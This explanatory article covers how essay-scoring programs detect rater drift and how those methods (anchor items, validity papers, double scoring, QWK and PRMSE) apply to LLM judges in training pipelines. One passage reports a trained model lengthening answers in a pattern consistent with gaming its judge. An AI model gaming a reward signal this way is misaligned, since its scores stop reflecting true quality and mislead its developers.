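# Monitoring AI judges for drift using practices from standardized essay scoring

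## What is drift, and why does it matter for AI judges?

Rater drift is a change over time in the standard a rater applies, so that the same work would get a different score. A rater is any person or program that scores work by written criteria, such as a person reading school essays, a scoring engine, or a large language model (LLM) grading text that another model wrote. Testing organizations have long had to control drift, because a 4 on this year's essay should mean what a 4 meant last year. Developers of language models now face a similar problem because they use LLMs to score the output of other LLMs, including during training, when a shift in the scoring standard can change what the trained model learns.

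### How an essay gets its score

A constructed response is an answer that the test taker produces rather than picks from a list, such as an essay, the written steps of a mathematics solution, or a recording of speech. People usually score these answers. McClellan (2010), writing as director of human constructed-response scoring at the American testing organization ETS, describes how this is usually done in *Constructed-Response Scoring*.

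The central document is the rubric, the written criteria for each score. Raters need training to apply it, even if they know the subject. New raters study sample responses that have already been scored, discuss the reasons for those scores, practise, and then score a calibration set alone. A rater who falls short of the required agreement is retrained and can try once more. Anyone who fails again cannot score during that shift. Everyone, including those who passed, must calibrate again for the next shift.

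A rubric's wording affects how much raters must decide for themselves. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric in which a score of 3 originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. Each rater has to decide what "thorough" means, and may decide differently in a later month. The revised rubric required the relevant concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type improved agreement between raters by up to 30%.

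Raters work in teams of six to ten under a scoring leader, an experienced rater with a record of accurate scoring. A panel of content experts, generally test developers and scoring leaders, chooses clear examples of each score level and sets their reference scores, the scores treated as correct. At least two experts independently verify each one. During live scoring, the leader re-reads scored work (backreading) and monitors how raters score validity papers, which are responses that already have reference scores and are placed in the queue without labels.

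### Where LLM judges sit in a training pipeline

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs, usually those of another model. It reads the task, one or more responses and often a rubric, then returns a number, a verdict or a preference between two responses. Developers use LLM judges when a simple program cannot check the answer, as when they need to assess the quality of advice rather than verify code with test cases.

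The first use is in reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-reward responses more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a set of about 105,000 prompts used to train a reasoning model this way. Programs checked the responses to prompts that involved mathematics, code or precise instructions. For the general chat prompts, about a fifth of the total, an LLM judge scored each response between 0 and 1, in some cases using a reference answer. By default, one model, Qwen3 32B, did all of this judging.

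Other laboratories score responses differently. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025) gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item of a rubric written for that question, and the reward is a weighted combination of these scores. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA had one judge compare every pair of responses to the same prompt. An LLM can also label which of two responses is better so that developers can train a separate reward model on the labels, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains.

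Judges also filter training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that simulates a model using software tools. An LLM judge checks each simulated session against the rubric for its task, and only sessions that meet the criteria go into training. For the legal model in *LegalOne* (2026), a judge scored each sample from 1 to 10 on several qualities, and the developers discarded any sample that scored below 7 on any of them. A judge's standard can also affect texts the judge never reads. For the German-language model in *From Data to Device* (2026), a judge rated part of the corpus, and the developers then trained a small regression model on those ratings to estimate the quality of the rest.

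The remaining use is comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) built a judge that checks how-to instructions for a critical failure, meaning a flaw bad enough to keep the reader from reaching the goal. They ran it on 7,000 tasks and followed five Olmo training runs from early pretraining onward. Such comparisons can also determine which version of a model the developers present. *Autorubric* (2026) evaluated a model every five training steps and reported the results of step 25 because it had the highest score of the ten checkpoints monitored.

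### Severity, random error and drift

Suppose a rater scores ten essays on a scale of 1 to 6 in March, then scores the same ten again in June without seeing the earlier marks. An expert panel has already agreed on a reference score for each essay.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
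| March | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| June | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

In March the rater misses the reference score on four essays, scoring two a point too high and two a point too low. The misses cancel out, so the mean is right. This is random error, which is unfair to the writers of those four essays but does not push scores up or down overall. In June the rater misses on five essays and scores all of them too low. The rater now shows severity, a consistent tendency to score lower than the reference. The opposite tendency is called leniency. The drift is the half-point fall in the mean score between the two months.

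Drift is a change in a rater's own scoring over time, so a rater can be severe, scoring lower than the reference, without drifting. A colleague who averaged 3.0 on these essays in both months would be an example, and a testing program could correct for that severity by adding half a point. *CASMA Research Report 55* (2022) classifies both severity and inaccuracy as rater effects, meaning variation in scores that comes from the rater rather than the examinee's performance.

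Ten essays are too few to support firm conclusions. Five scores fell between March and June, and none rose. If rises and falls were equally likely, five changes would all go in the same direction one time in sixteen. Counting exact matches with the reference would not have caused much concern either, because the count fell only from six to five.

Testing researchers often define drift for a whole group of raters. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) ask whether raters at a second administration score differently from those at the first, who may be entirely different people. Drift can be small under close supervision. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters grew slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.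 The estimated cumulative effect was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. That figure comes from one established testing program and doesn't show how much an unsupervised judge would drift.

The damage drift does in an LLM judge depends on how the judge's scores are used. A filter with a fixed cut-off has no protection against drift. Had the *LegalOne* judge become one point more severe halfway through the job, the filter would have discarded samples that previously just passed with a 7. Checkpoint comparisons are also vulnerable if the judge changes between checkpoints and nobody re-scores the earlier one. If the judge has become more lenient, the later checkpoint can appear better than the earlier one when the model hasn't improved.

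When a judge's scores are used as rewards, the effect of drift depends on whether it changes all scores equally. The *Olmo 3* recipe trains on each response's advantage, which is its raw score *r* minus the mean score of all the responses to that prompt. If the judge lowers every score by the same amount *c*, the advantage stays the same, because (*r* − *c*) − (mean − *c*) = *r* − mean. A uniform rise in severity therefore doesn't change the training signal, at least until scores pile up at the bottom of the scale. But if the judge becomes more generous only to long responses, their advantage rises relative to that of short responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to write longer responses.

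### Four things that can move a stream of scores

In practice, nobody re-scores everything. A scoring program receives a stream of scores on new work, and if the average falls one month, a change in the rater is only one possible cause.

McClellan lists three causes of drift among human raters: changes in the training materials, in what the training emphasizes, and in who does the scoring. The counterpart for an LLM judge is a version change, in which the model, prompt or serving system behind it is replaced or silently updated. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that, even with the same rubric, different judges led to meaningfully different trained models.

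A change in average scores may also reflect a change in the work being scored. A weaker group of students should lower the average, and a better-taught group should raise it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes one way to allow for this. Each week, human raters label about 300 of the short texts that explain recommendations to users, and the developers compare the judge's labels and each rater's labels with the majority label. When a week's sample is hard, the raters disagree more, so the range of acceptable results for the judge widens. The paper assumes that a well-aligned judge will not stay aligned, but in every weekly sample of its large online test, the judge remained within the human range.

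Reference scores can change as well, since they come from people. When Chang and colleagues first asked annotators to mark critical failures, agreement was poor, at 0.273 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the training materials, added examples, and screened the annotators, agreement rose to 0.593. Labels from the first group would have set a different standard from labels by the second. So when a program renews its reference scores with a new panel, a rater's measured accuracy can change even if the rater scores exactly as before. If the program then retrains its raters to match the new panel, the live scores will change too.

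The meaning of the rubric can also change. In Mcclellan's example, an answer that called Pluto a planet became wrong when astronomers revised the definition, although the test question stayed the same. Content experts then have to decide whether the item can still be used to compare one year with another. Some training pipelines change the criteria on purpose. The *DR Tulu* rubrics evolve while the model trains, so a reward of 0.6 may not reflect the same demands early and late in training.

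The purpose of monitoring is to tell these causes apart, which matters because they need different remedies. A drifting rater needs retraining or replacement, whereas a fall in scores caused by weaker essays requires no correction to the scoring. The basic method is to hold everything constant except the suspected cause. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies this method to LLM judges with anchor items, a fixed set of responses with frozen human scores that the judge re-scores at regular intervals. Because the items and their human scores stay fixed, any lasting change in the judge's scores comes from the judge. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) instead holds the judge constant to study the model in training. It uses one judge, one scoring protocol and the same 76 tasks for 16 checkpoints of an Olmo model. Only the checkpoint is meant to vary, so the comparison is valid only as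 long as the judge stays the same.

### How essay scoring differs from a training pipeline

People tire during a shift and learn over a season, which is why ETS raters recalibrate so often. A model with fixed weights does neither. Chang and colleagues trained a small open judge partly for this stability, since results from a commercial model accessed over the internet are not reproducible. But not every judge has fixed weights. Moonshot AI kept updating the critic of Kimi K2 during reinforcement learning so that its standards would keep pace with the model it was judging. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained is also the judge, and its developers train its abilities to generate and to judge together. Because these judges are meant to change, monitoring has to check whether the changes improve their judgments.

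A scoring project employs many raters, whose individual leanings offset one another to some extent in the overall average. Their disagreements also give early warning of a problem. If one rater keeps scoring inaccurately, the program can cancel that person's scores and send the papers to another rater. An AI training pipeline often has a single judge, whose errors affect every score and don't average out, however many responses it reads. By the time anyone notices, the model being trained has learned from those errors, and the developers may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

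An AI judge can also rescore old essays for almost nothing, whereas a human reader has to be paid to read them again. The main expense with a judge is getting human labels to check whether its scores were right. Chang and colleagues put the price of scoring 7,000 responses with GPT 5 at around $15, while human labels on 200 responses cost them $3,600.

The largest difference is how quickly the work adapts to the scorer. Students may learn over the years what essay raters like, but a model in training adapts within hours because the algorithm rewards whatever raises the score. In a typical *Olmo 3* run, one training step took about 1,000 seconds, or about 86 steps a day. When Chang and colleagues removed a reward that held responses to a set length, the models' answers grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the length of the reference texts, and their scores rose steeply in a pattern consistent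 with gaming the judge. This is overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the judge's score after true quality has stopped rising. The judge's weights had not changed, so a drift check on old, fixed responses would not have detected the problem.

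## How do testing organizations check human scorers during scoring?

Testing organizations check raters before live scoring starts and keep checking until it ends. During live scoring, they compare some of each rater's scores with a reference score, a leader's score or another rater's score. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) gives ETS's recommendations for these checks. The *Smarter Balanced Summative Assessments 2024–25 Technical Report* (California Department of Education, 2026) describes the checks in a working program with a pool of more than 5,000 raters.

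### Before the first live response

A new essay rater in California starts with the rubric and a set of scored samples with explanations. The rubric covers organization, the use of evidence, and the conventions of written English. The rater scores five responses for organization alone, then reads the correct scores and the reasons for them. The rater repeats this for evidence and for conventions, then scores a set on all three. Training usually takes a day for short answers and can take five for essays. Experienced raters also have to complete the training.

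Raters next take a qualifying test. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* describes the test used in a program scored jointly with Massachusetts. The test developer, Cognia, supplies sets of ten clear, typical responses, and Massachusetts officials approve the scoring standard. To score an item, a rater must match the reference score on at least seven responses in one of two sets, with no score in that set more than a point off.

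Ten responses are a weak test of a rater's accuracy. Suppose a rater would match the reference score on only 60% of papers in the long run, and never misses by more than a point. If the misses are independent, that rater has a 38% chance of passing one set and a 62% chance of passing at least one of two. California also requires newly qualified raters of its writing and research items to score an extra batch of validity papers in a practice environment. They move to live scoring only if they are accurate enough.

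English exam boards follow much the same order. *Online standardisation*, by England's exam regulator Ofqual, divides the preparation into up to three phases, called familiarisation, practice and qualification. According to *Marking of examination scripts*, by the Welsh board WJEC, its examiners mark eight pre-marked responses to each question before live marking.

Qualifying once is weak evidence of how a rater will score next month, so many programs repeat the test. ETS raters take a calibration test before every shift, as McClellan described. McCaffrey and colleagues base the interval on the stakes of the test, the scoring method and the raters' experience, and recommend new training after a long break. Calibration can catch a rater who starts the day with the wrong standard. But raters know they are taking a test, and may read its ten responses more carefully than the live ones they score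 late in the afternoon.

### Validity papers

Validity papers come without that warning, since raters can't tell them from live responses. English exam boards call them seeds. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that senior examiners pick real student responses before marking starts, agree on a mark for each, and have them mixed in at random with the other responses. This doesn't disadvantage the students whose responses are chosen, because only the senior examiners' mark counts towards their results, however many other examiners mark the response later (Ofqual, *Marking consistency metrics*, 2016).

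In California, some validity papers come from Smarter Balanced, the consortium of states that shares the test. Managers at the scoring contractor, Measurement Incorporated, choose and approve the rest. They want the selection to resemble the live responses but contain enough examples of every score, including rare ones.

*Quality assessment*, from the large English exam board AQA, describes software that compares an examiner's mark for each seed with the agreed mark as soon as the examiner enters it. If the difference exceeds a set tolerance, the software immediately alerts the examiner and the team leader. California instead evaluates raters on their accumulated results. A rater earns 2 points for matching the reference score, 1 for being a point away and 0 for anything worse. A statistical model then estimates the rater's accuracy from the particular papers the rater received, and the contractor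 repeats the calculation several times a day.

McCaffrey and colleagues illustrate the choice of seeding rate with two case studies that use invented programs and figures. In the first, an experienced group scores admissions test essays all year. About every twentieth response is a validity paper, and each scoring leader watches 12 raters. In the second, raters score a school social studies test for only three weeks a year. Because these raters work intermittently, every tenth response is a validity paper and each leader watches only six raters.

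Even so, one day provides little evidence about one rater. If one paper in twenty is a validity paper, a rater who scores 200 responses in a day sees ten of them. A rater who is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer of the ten right on about one day in eight, even if their standard hasn't changed. A program that acted on each bad day would stop many competent raters. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of validity papers before calculating a rater's agreement.

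Validity papers measure accuracy only on answers that someone selected, so a larger sample would not solve every problem. If students start answering a question in a way that no validity paper represents, raters can score those answers wrongly and still do very well on the validity papers. Using a single reference score is also a simplification. Ofqual acknowledges in its update to *Marking consistency metrics* that some responses may have more than one legitimate mark, which the seeding system does not capture. This matters most for long essays, where two experts can reasonably differ. AQA has used double scoring instead of seeds for such answers.

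### Backreading

In backreading, team leaders re-read live responses that raters have already scored, which validity papers don't cover. In California, team leaders re-read some of every rater's work each day at the beginning of a project, then become more selective as the raters improve. In the first ETS case study, leaders re-read at least one or two responses per rater in each session and focus the rest of their backreading on raters with weak validity results.

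Rhode Island also uses backreading for diagnosis. When validity papers or double scoring suggest that a rater has drifted, the software queues that rater's scored work for leaders, who look for a pattern in the errors and return examples with the correct scores. If the same error appears in many responses, leaders send back a representative few and correct the rest themselves. Validity papers could show that a rater is too lenient, but backreading can show the reason, such as giving full credit to answers that only restate the question.

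This check compares a rater's score with one leader's judgement. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that a leader's score isn't a consensus score like those a panel sets for validity papers. A leader who has drifted will "correct" accurate raters and may pull a whole team towards the wrong standard.

Raters can't take special care over the responses chosen for backreading, because the leader selects them after they are scored. But the leader may see the rater's score before forming an opinion and may lean towards it, especially when the response falls between two scores. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) describes an arrangement that avoids this for essays, in which software sends some marked scripts to a team leader or another examiner and hides the first mark.

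Checks are harder to hide from examiners when scripts are on paper. A WJEC examiner marks ten scripts and sends them to a senior colleague. After feedback, the examiner sends in the first third of their allocated scripts, knowing that the senior colleague will check this early work. The senior colleague reviews 25 of those scripts, which would not show whether the examiner became more severe after the first third.

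### Double scoring

In double scoring, the software picks responses at random and sends each to a second rater, who scores it independently. Neither rater knows that someone else is scoring the response. The program can then calculate how often the raters agree. Double scoring is the only live check that doesn't need an expert to decide the correct score.

Double scoring can miss errors because two raters can agree on the wrong score. McCaffrey and colleagues warn that agreement between raters is not proof that they are using the rubric as intended. If everyone in a pool became one point more severe on the same day, the agreement rate would stay the same, except near the bottom of the scale, where scores can't fall further. When two raters disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

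California gives the second reading only to "expert raters", the people with the best results on validity papers. The contractor updates this status daily. A disagreement is then more likely to mean that the first rater made an error. But the agreement figure measures agreement between an ordinary rater and an unusually good one, so it isn't directly comparable with a figure from a program that picks both at random.

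Testing organizations also handle disagreements between scorers differently. In California, when two scores for the same response differ by more than a point, the software discards both, sends the response out to be scored again, and lists the raters in a report for their directors. For English essays, Ofqual describes a process in which a third examiner decides the mark if the first two examiners' marks differ by more than the tolerance. Examiners who repeatedly fall outside the tolerance may have to stop marking.

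Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* describes a problem with resolving differences between the two scores when a program double-scores only a portion of responses, typically 10–20% in US state tests. A student whose response happens to be sampled gets a chance to have their score corrected that other students don't get.

The programs described so far combine the three live checks in different proportions.

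| Program | Validity papers | Double scoring | Backreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5% | 10% of human-scored responses | Every rater daily at first, then selective |
| Rhode Island | 5% | 10% of responses to items scored only by people | Raters whose other results suggest drift |
| ETS case study 1 (invented) | 5% | 5% | At least 1–2 responses per rater per session |
| ETS case study 2 (invented) | 10% | All responses | No rate given |

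Double-scoring a small percentage of responses can provide plenty of data on scorer agreement. Rhode Island's joint scoring with Massachusetts produced more than 7,000 double-scored responses for every item in its agreement tables. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, reports that in the national writing assessment, a second scorer rates 5% of responses to items with many responses and 25% to items with few. The precision of an agreement statistic depends mainly on the number of double-scored responses, so items with fewer responses need a higher rate.

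### What happens to a drifting rater

The first remedy is usually feedback. California's software finds the items on which a rater has recently been inaccurate and assembles a set of responses for that rater to review. In Rhode Island, a rater whose validity results have fallen gets a message that their accuracy is "below average" or "unsatisfactory", advising them to pause and reread the training materials and telling them that the team leader will help.

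Feedback affects only future scores. To correct scores already given, Rhode Island voids the work of any rater with an "unsatisfactory" result until accuracy improves, and other raters score those responses again. California likewise cancels everything a rater scored during a period of poor performance. The seeding rate also matters here because the program has to decide when the poor period began. With fewer validity papers, it knows less precisely when the rater was last accurate, so it must either re-score more good work or leave more bad scores in place.

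For paper scripts, WJEC can also adjust an examiner's marks. Senior staff can leave the marks unchanged, adjust them across all or part of the mark range, or have a senior examiner re-mark the scripts. Adjustment takes less work than re-marking, but it can't correct for an examiner who is too severe on half the scripts and too lenient on the rest.

Testing organizations often remove a scorer from only one item at first. In Rhode Island, a rater who fails to improve must stop scoring that item but can continue with others where the validity results are satisfactory. WJEC has a similar rule, and an examiner who is inaccurate on every question stops marking altogether. McCaffrey and colleagues advise against using equally strict thresholds for hiring and dismissal because they consider losing a good rater less harmful than hiring a bad one.

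### Watching the whole pool

Correcting raters one at a time is inefficient if they have all drifted in the same direction, so California's managers check whether the group consistently scores validity papers too high or too low. If it does, the managers have everyone review training responses of the kind they are getting wrong, and may add new examples that clarify the line between two scores.

Both ETS case studies use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), an agreement statistic that corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For the admissions test, staff calculate one QWK each month between raters' scores and the reference scores on validity papers, and another between pairs of raters in the double-scored sample. They compare the results with monthly figures from the past two years, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.85 for validity papers and from 0.73 to 0.83 for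 pairs of raters. A lower range for pairs is to be expected because both scores in a pair contain a rater's errors, whereas a panel has worked to remove such errors from the reference scores.

The program investigates when a result falls outside its historical range or moves in one direction for several months. It watches for such trends because a slow decline could stay inside the range for most of a year. It also temporarily checks more often when it takes on many new raters or a new group of test takers.

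Having both figures helps narrow down the cause. If agreement with the validity papers falls while raters still agree with one another, the raters have probably shifted their standards in the same direction, or something is wrong with the papers. If both figures fall, the raters are more likely to be diverging. Neither figure directly compares this year's standard with last year's, so the program also has raters re-score old responses once a year.

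Scoring for the social studies test takes only three weeks, so its staff calculate the same statistics daily instead of monthly. They investigate when QWK falls below 0.80 for validity papers or 0.75 for pairs of raters, breaking the results down by score to find where raters are having difficulty. All the raters may need retraining, and in a bad case the program cancels scores and starts again.

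A validity QWK of 0.79 would therefore be acceptable in the first program but prompt an investigation in the second. McCaffrey and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every test, and California's results show how much the choice matters. Smarter Balanced recommends reviewing an item if its QWK is below 0.20, among other criteria. ETS, which runs the program for the state, raised that limit to 0.70. Under the stricter rule, 393 of 1,205 human-scored items needed review after the 2024–25 scoring, and most flags came from low QWK. These items were in regular use in an established program that had all the checks described above.

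### How much do raters differ?

The best evidence on what such checks detect comes from *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022), which analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to 15,087 validity papers in a large US testing program in spring 2017. The papers were all short answers scored from 0 to 2. The program used validity papers at a rate of 5%, double-scored 15% of responses, and focused its backreading on raters with weak results.

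Palermo measured how far each score was from the reference score, in either direction. The average distance was 0.15, equivalent to a one-point error on about every seventh paper. Palermo then used a statistical model to divide the variation in these distances among possible sources. Differences between papers accounted for 22% of the variation, while differences between raters and between test items accounted for only 3% each, and differences between teams for less than 1%. The model couldn't assign the remaining 71% to any of these sources. This remainder includes cases where a particular rater had trouble with a particular paper.

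The response being scored affected accuracy far more than who the rater was. Experience, education and current work as a teacher made no detectable difference. Performance on the qualifying test modestly predicted later accuracy. Raters who passed despite giving a score more than a point off during qualification were slightly less accurate afterwards.

All of the raters had passed a qualifying test and were working under supervision. Palermo, who works for Measurement Incorporated, suggests that these controls are probably why the raters differed so little. The study doesn't show how much they would have differed without the controls, so the small share for raters doesn't mean that monitoring is unnecessary.

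Accuracy across the whole group did not change meaningfully over the scoring period, but individual raters varied considerably from day to day. These results are less informative about severity, because a rater who scored every seventh paper a point too high in the first week and every seventh paper a point too low in the third would have the same average distance from the reference scores in both weeks. To detect that change, a program has to track the direction of errors, as California does when it compares raters' average scores with the reference average.

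### Keeping the validity papers accurate

Because papers differ so much in difficulty, a poor validity result may reflect the paper more than the rater. A wrong reference score is worse, because it counts against raters who score the paper correctly. Differences from the reference scores suggest a problem with the rater if one rater differs on many papers, and a problem with the paper if many raters differ from its reference score.

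In the first ETS case study, the program reviews its validity and calibration papers every quarter. Staff flag any paper on which fewer than 60% of ratings match the reference score exactly, or on which 3% or more are discrepant, generally meaning more than a point away. A content expert then rereads the response alongside these statistics. If the reference score is wrong, the program removes the paper and replaces it. A response too close to the border between two scores to be a fair test can become a training example, with an explanation of why it earns one score and not the other.

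The social studies program checks the statistics daily. Its limits are stricter because raters give identical scores more often on a short scale. It flags papers below 80% exact agreement on a scale of 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 2, the limits are 70% exact agreement and 2% discrepant ratings. Staff may wait until a paper has 50 ratings before acting, unless the early results are very bad.

Example papers can become obsolete even when their scores are correct. McCaffrey and colleagues note that this can happen when the ways test takers respond change over time. Each summer, California's contractor prepares new training material for areas where validity results or agreement were weak, and for valid student approaches that the original examples did not cover.

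In the ETS case study, an expert has to read a paper before it can be removed for poor statistics. If a program automatically dropped every paper its raters found difficult, the remaining set would be easier, and the raters' measured accuracy would rise even if they scored students' work no better. If the whole pool of raters had drifted, the papers with the lowest agreement might be the ones that showed it.

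## What do agreement statistics reveal, and what do they hide?

An agreement statistic summarizes many pairs of scores in one number that is easy to track over time. But very different patterns of error can produce the same number, and a rater can drift without changing it. The Center for Assessment warns that agreement statistics cannot show how much inaccuracy a set of scores contains or what type it is.

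### Seven statistics for one judge

Suppose human raters score 100 essays on a scale of 1 to 6, giving 25 essays each a 2, 3, 4 and 5. An LLM judge then scores every essay exactly one point higher. The table shows how this judge does on seven common statistics if the human scores contain no error. The formulas follow *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for RSMTool, an ETS toolkit for evaluating scoring engines.

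In the formulas, *H* is the human score and *M* is the judge's score. *T* is the true score, the average a response would get from an unlimited number of trained raters. Variance (var) is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root. Covariance (cov) measures how much two sets of scores rise and fall together.

| Statistic | Formula | Result |
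|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of essays where *M* = *H* | 0% |
| Adjacent agreement | Share of essays where *M* and *H* differ by at most 1 | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 2 cov(*M*, *H*) / [var(*M*) + var(*H*) + (mean *M* − mean *H*)²] | 0.71 |
| Correlation | cov(*M*, *H*) / [SD(*M*) × SD(*H*)] | 1.00 |
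| Standardized mean difference (SMD) | (mean *M* − mean *H*) / SD(*H*) | 0.89 |
| Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) | 1 − mean of (*M* − *T*)² / var(*T*) | 0.20 |

Exact agreement treats a one-point miss the same as a five-point miss, and it counts chance matches in full. Adjacent agreement counts scores that differ by one point as matches, so on a scale of 0 to 2, a judge that gave every response a 1 would reach 100%.

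Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches expected by chance. Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the share of essays the humans gave a certain score by the share the judge gave that score, then adding up the results for all scores. Here the humans and the judge both used the scores 3, 4 and 5, each for a quarter of the essays, so chance agreement is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 19%. The judge never matches the humans, which is worse than chance, so kappa is negative. But kappa would be just as low if every miss were three points instead of one and chance agreement stayed the same.

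Correlation doesn't measure severity. It doesn't change if the judge adds a point to every score or halves the distance between all of them. An audit of twelve LLM judges found large gaps in severity between judges with equal correlations. The SMD, by contrast, compares only the averages, so shuffling the judge's scores at random among the essays would leave it unchanged.

### Why QWK is still 0.71

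QWK is the usual headline figure in essay scoring, and 0.71 would pass many programs' minimum for a judge that got every essay wrong. The reason is easier to see when the formula is rearranged. The mean squared difference between two sets of scores is

mean of (*M* − *H*)² = var(*M*) + var(*H*) + (mean *M* − mean *H*)² − 2 cov(*M*, *H*).

Substituting this into the QWK formula gives

QWK = 1 − mean of (*M* − *H*)² / [var(*M*) + var(*H*) + (mean *M* − mean *H*)²].

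In the example, every difference is one point, so the mean squared difference is 1. Both variances are 1.25, and the squared gap in means is 1. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/(1.25 + 1.25 + 1) = 0.71.

The bottom of the fraction, 3.5, is the mean squared difference expected from pairing the judge's scores with the human scores at random. The judge does much better than random pairing, which raises its QWK. A shift in severity also increases both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so QWK falls less than it would if only the top increased. PRMSE divides by the variance of the true scores alone, so the same shift reduces it to 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.20.

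Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) cites the test publisher CTB's finding that a scoring engine can have a high QWK but a comparatively low rate of exact agreement. Such an engine usually gives scores one point away from the human ones. CTB therefore also checks whether exact agreement between engine and human is more than five percentage points below agreement between two humans.

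### The same error on different scales

QWK depends on how widely the scores are spread. If the humans had given half the essays a 3 and half a 4, the variances would fall to 0.25, and the judge that adds one point to every score would have a QWK of 0.33. If the humans had instead used the scores 0 to 9 equally often on a scale of 0 to 10, its QWK would be 0.94. The judge is wrong by one point on every essay in all these cases. One point matters less on a longer scale, but QWK would also change if only the mix of essays changed.

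Exact agreement also depends on the spread. When scores are either 0 or 1, two raters who each give a 1 to half the responses at random will agree 50% of the time. If each gives a 1 to 90% of them at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the correction makes it sensitive to the spread in another way. Two raters who agree on 90% of responses have a kappa of 0.80 if each gives equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but only 0.44 if 90% of each rater's scores are 1s.

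McCaffrey and colleagues note that shorter scales tend to produce higher exact agreement but lower QWK, and suggest somewhat lower QWK thresholds for them. A uniform minimum of 0.70, like the one ETS applies in California, is therefore harder to meet on a short-answer item scored from 0 to 2 than on an item with a longer scale.

This also affects a judge that scores a model in training. Suppose the judge's squared errors average 0.3, and the judge's scores and the human scores each have a variance of 1.25. QWK is then 0.88. If training makes the responses more alike and both variances fall to 0.5, QWK drops to 0.70, although the judge's errors are no larger. A fixed set of anchor items avoids this problem because the spread of its human scores never changes.

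### Correcting for errors in the human scores

The human scores so far have contained no error, but real ones always do. To see how much this matters, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems in the presence of label noise*. They kept one simulated engine's scores fixed and changed only the quality of the human raters. The engine's correlation with the average of two raters was 0.69 when the raters' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other, and rose to 0.86 when they correlated at 0.80.

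PRMSE corrects for this by estimating how well the judge predicts the true score, which nobody can observe directly. The calculation needs some responses with two independent human scores. Suppose every response has two, and the squared difference between them averages 0.40. Half of that, 0.20, estimates the error variance of a single score. Averaging the two scores halves that error variance to 0.10.

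Suppose the mean squared difference between the judge's score and the human average is 0.30, and the variance of the human averages is 1.10. Both figures include the 0.10 of human error. Subtracting it from each leaves 0.20 and 1.00, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.20/1.00 = 0.80. Without the correction, the result would be 1 − 0.30/1.10 = 0.73.

In the simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 whichever raters supplied the human scores, close to the 0.80 the engine achieved against the known true scores. But estimating PRMSE takes many double-scored responses. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With too few, the estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for the true value.

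The correction also assumes that human errors are random and average out to zero. If all the raters become lenient, their leniency becomes part of the "true" score, and a judge that stayed accurate will appear to have changed.

### The highest QWK that human scores allow

Human error also limits how high QWK can go. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives the limit from the reliability of the human scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between responses. Even an engine that ranked responses perfectly by true score would correlate with the human scores only up to the square root of their reliability. If the engine's scores also have the same mean and variance as the human scores, that square root is approximately the highest QWK it can reach.

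If two equally accurate human raters correlate at 0.60, each rater's scores have a reliability of 0.60, and the average of the two has a reliability of 0.75. A perfect engine could reach a QWK of about 0.87 against that average. An engine with as much random error as one human rater could reach about 0.67, the square root of 0.60 × 0.75. Both figures exceed the 0.60 correlation between the humans, so human–human agreement is not an upper limit on an engine's agreement with their average score.

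Uto estimated these limits for two public collections of essays.

| Collection | Two humans | Engine as accurate as one human | Perfect engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, eight essay prompts | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| ELLIPSE, essays by English learners | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

A scoring model called MTAA had a published average QWK of 0.69 on ELLIPSE, which is well above human–human agreement but leaves considerable room for improvement. The comparison is approximate because MTAA's developers split the essays into training and test sets differently. Any errors that both raters share would also make the real ceiling lower than the estimate.

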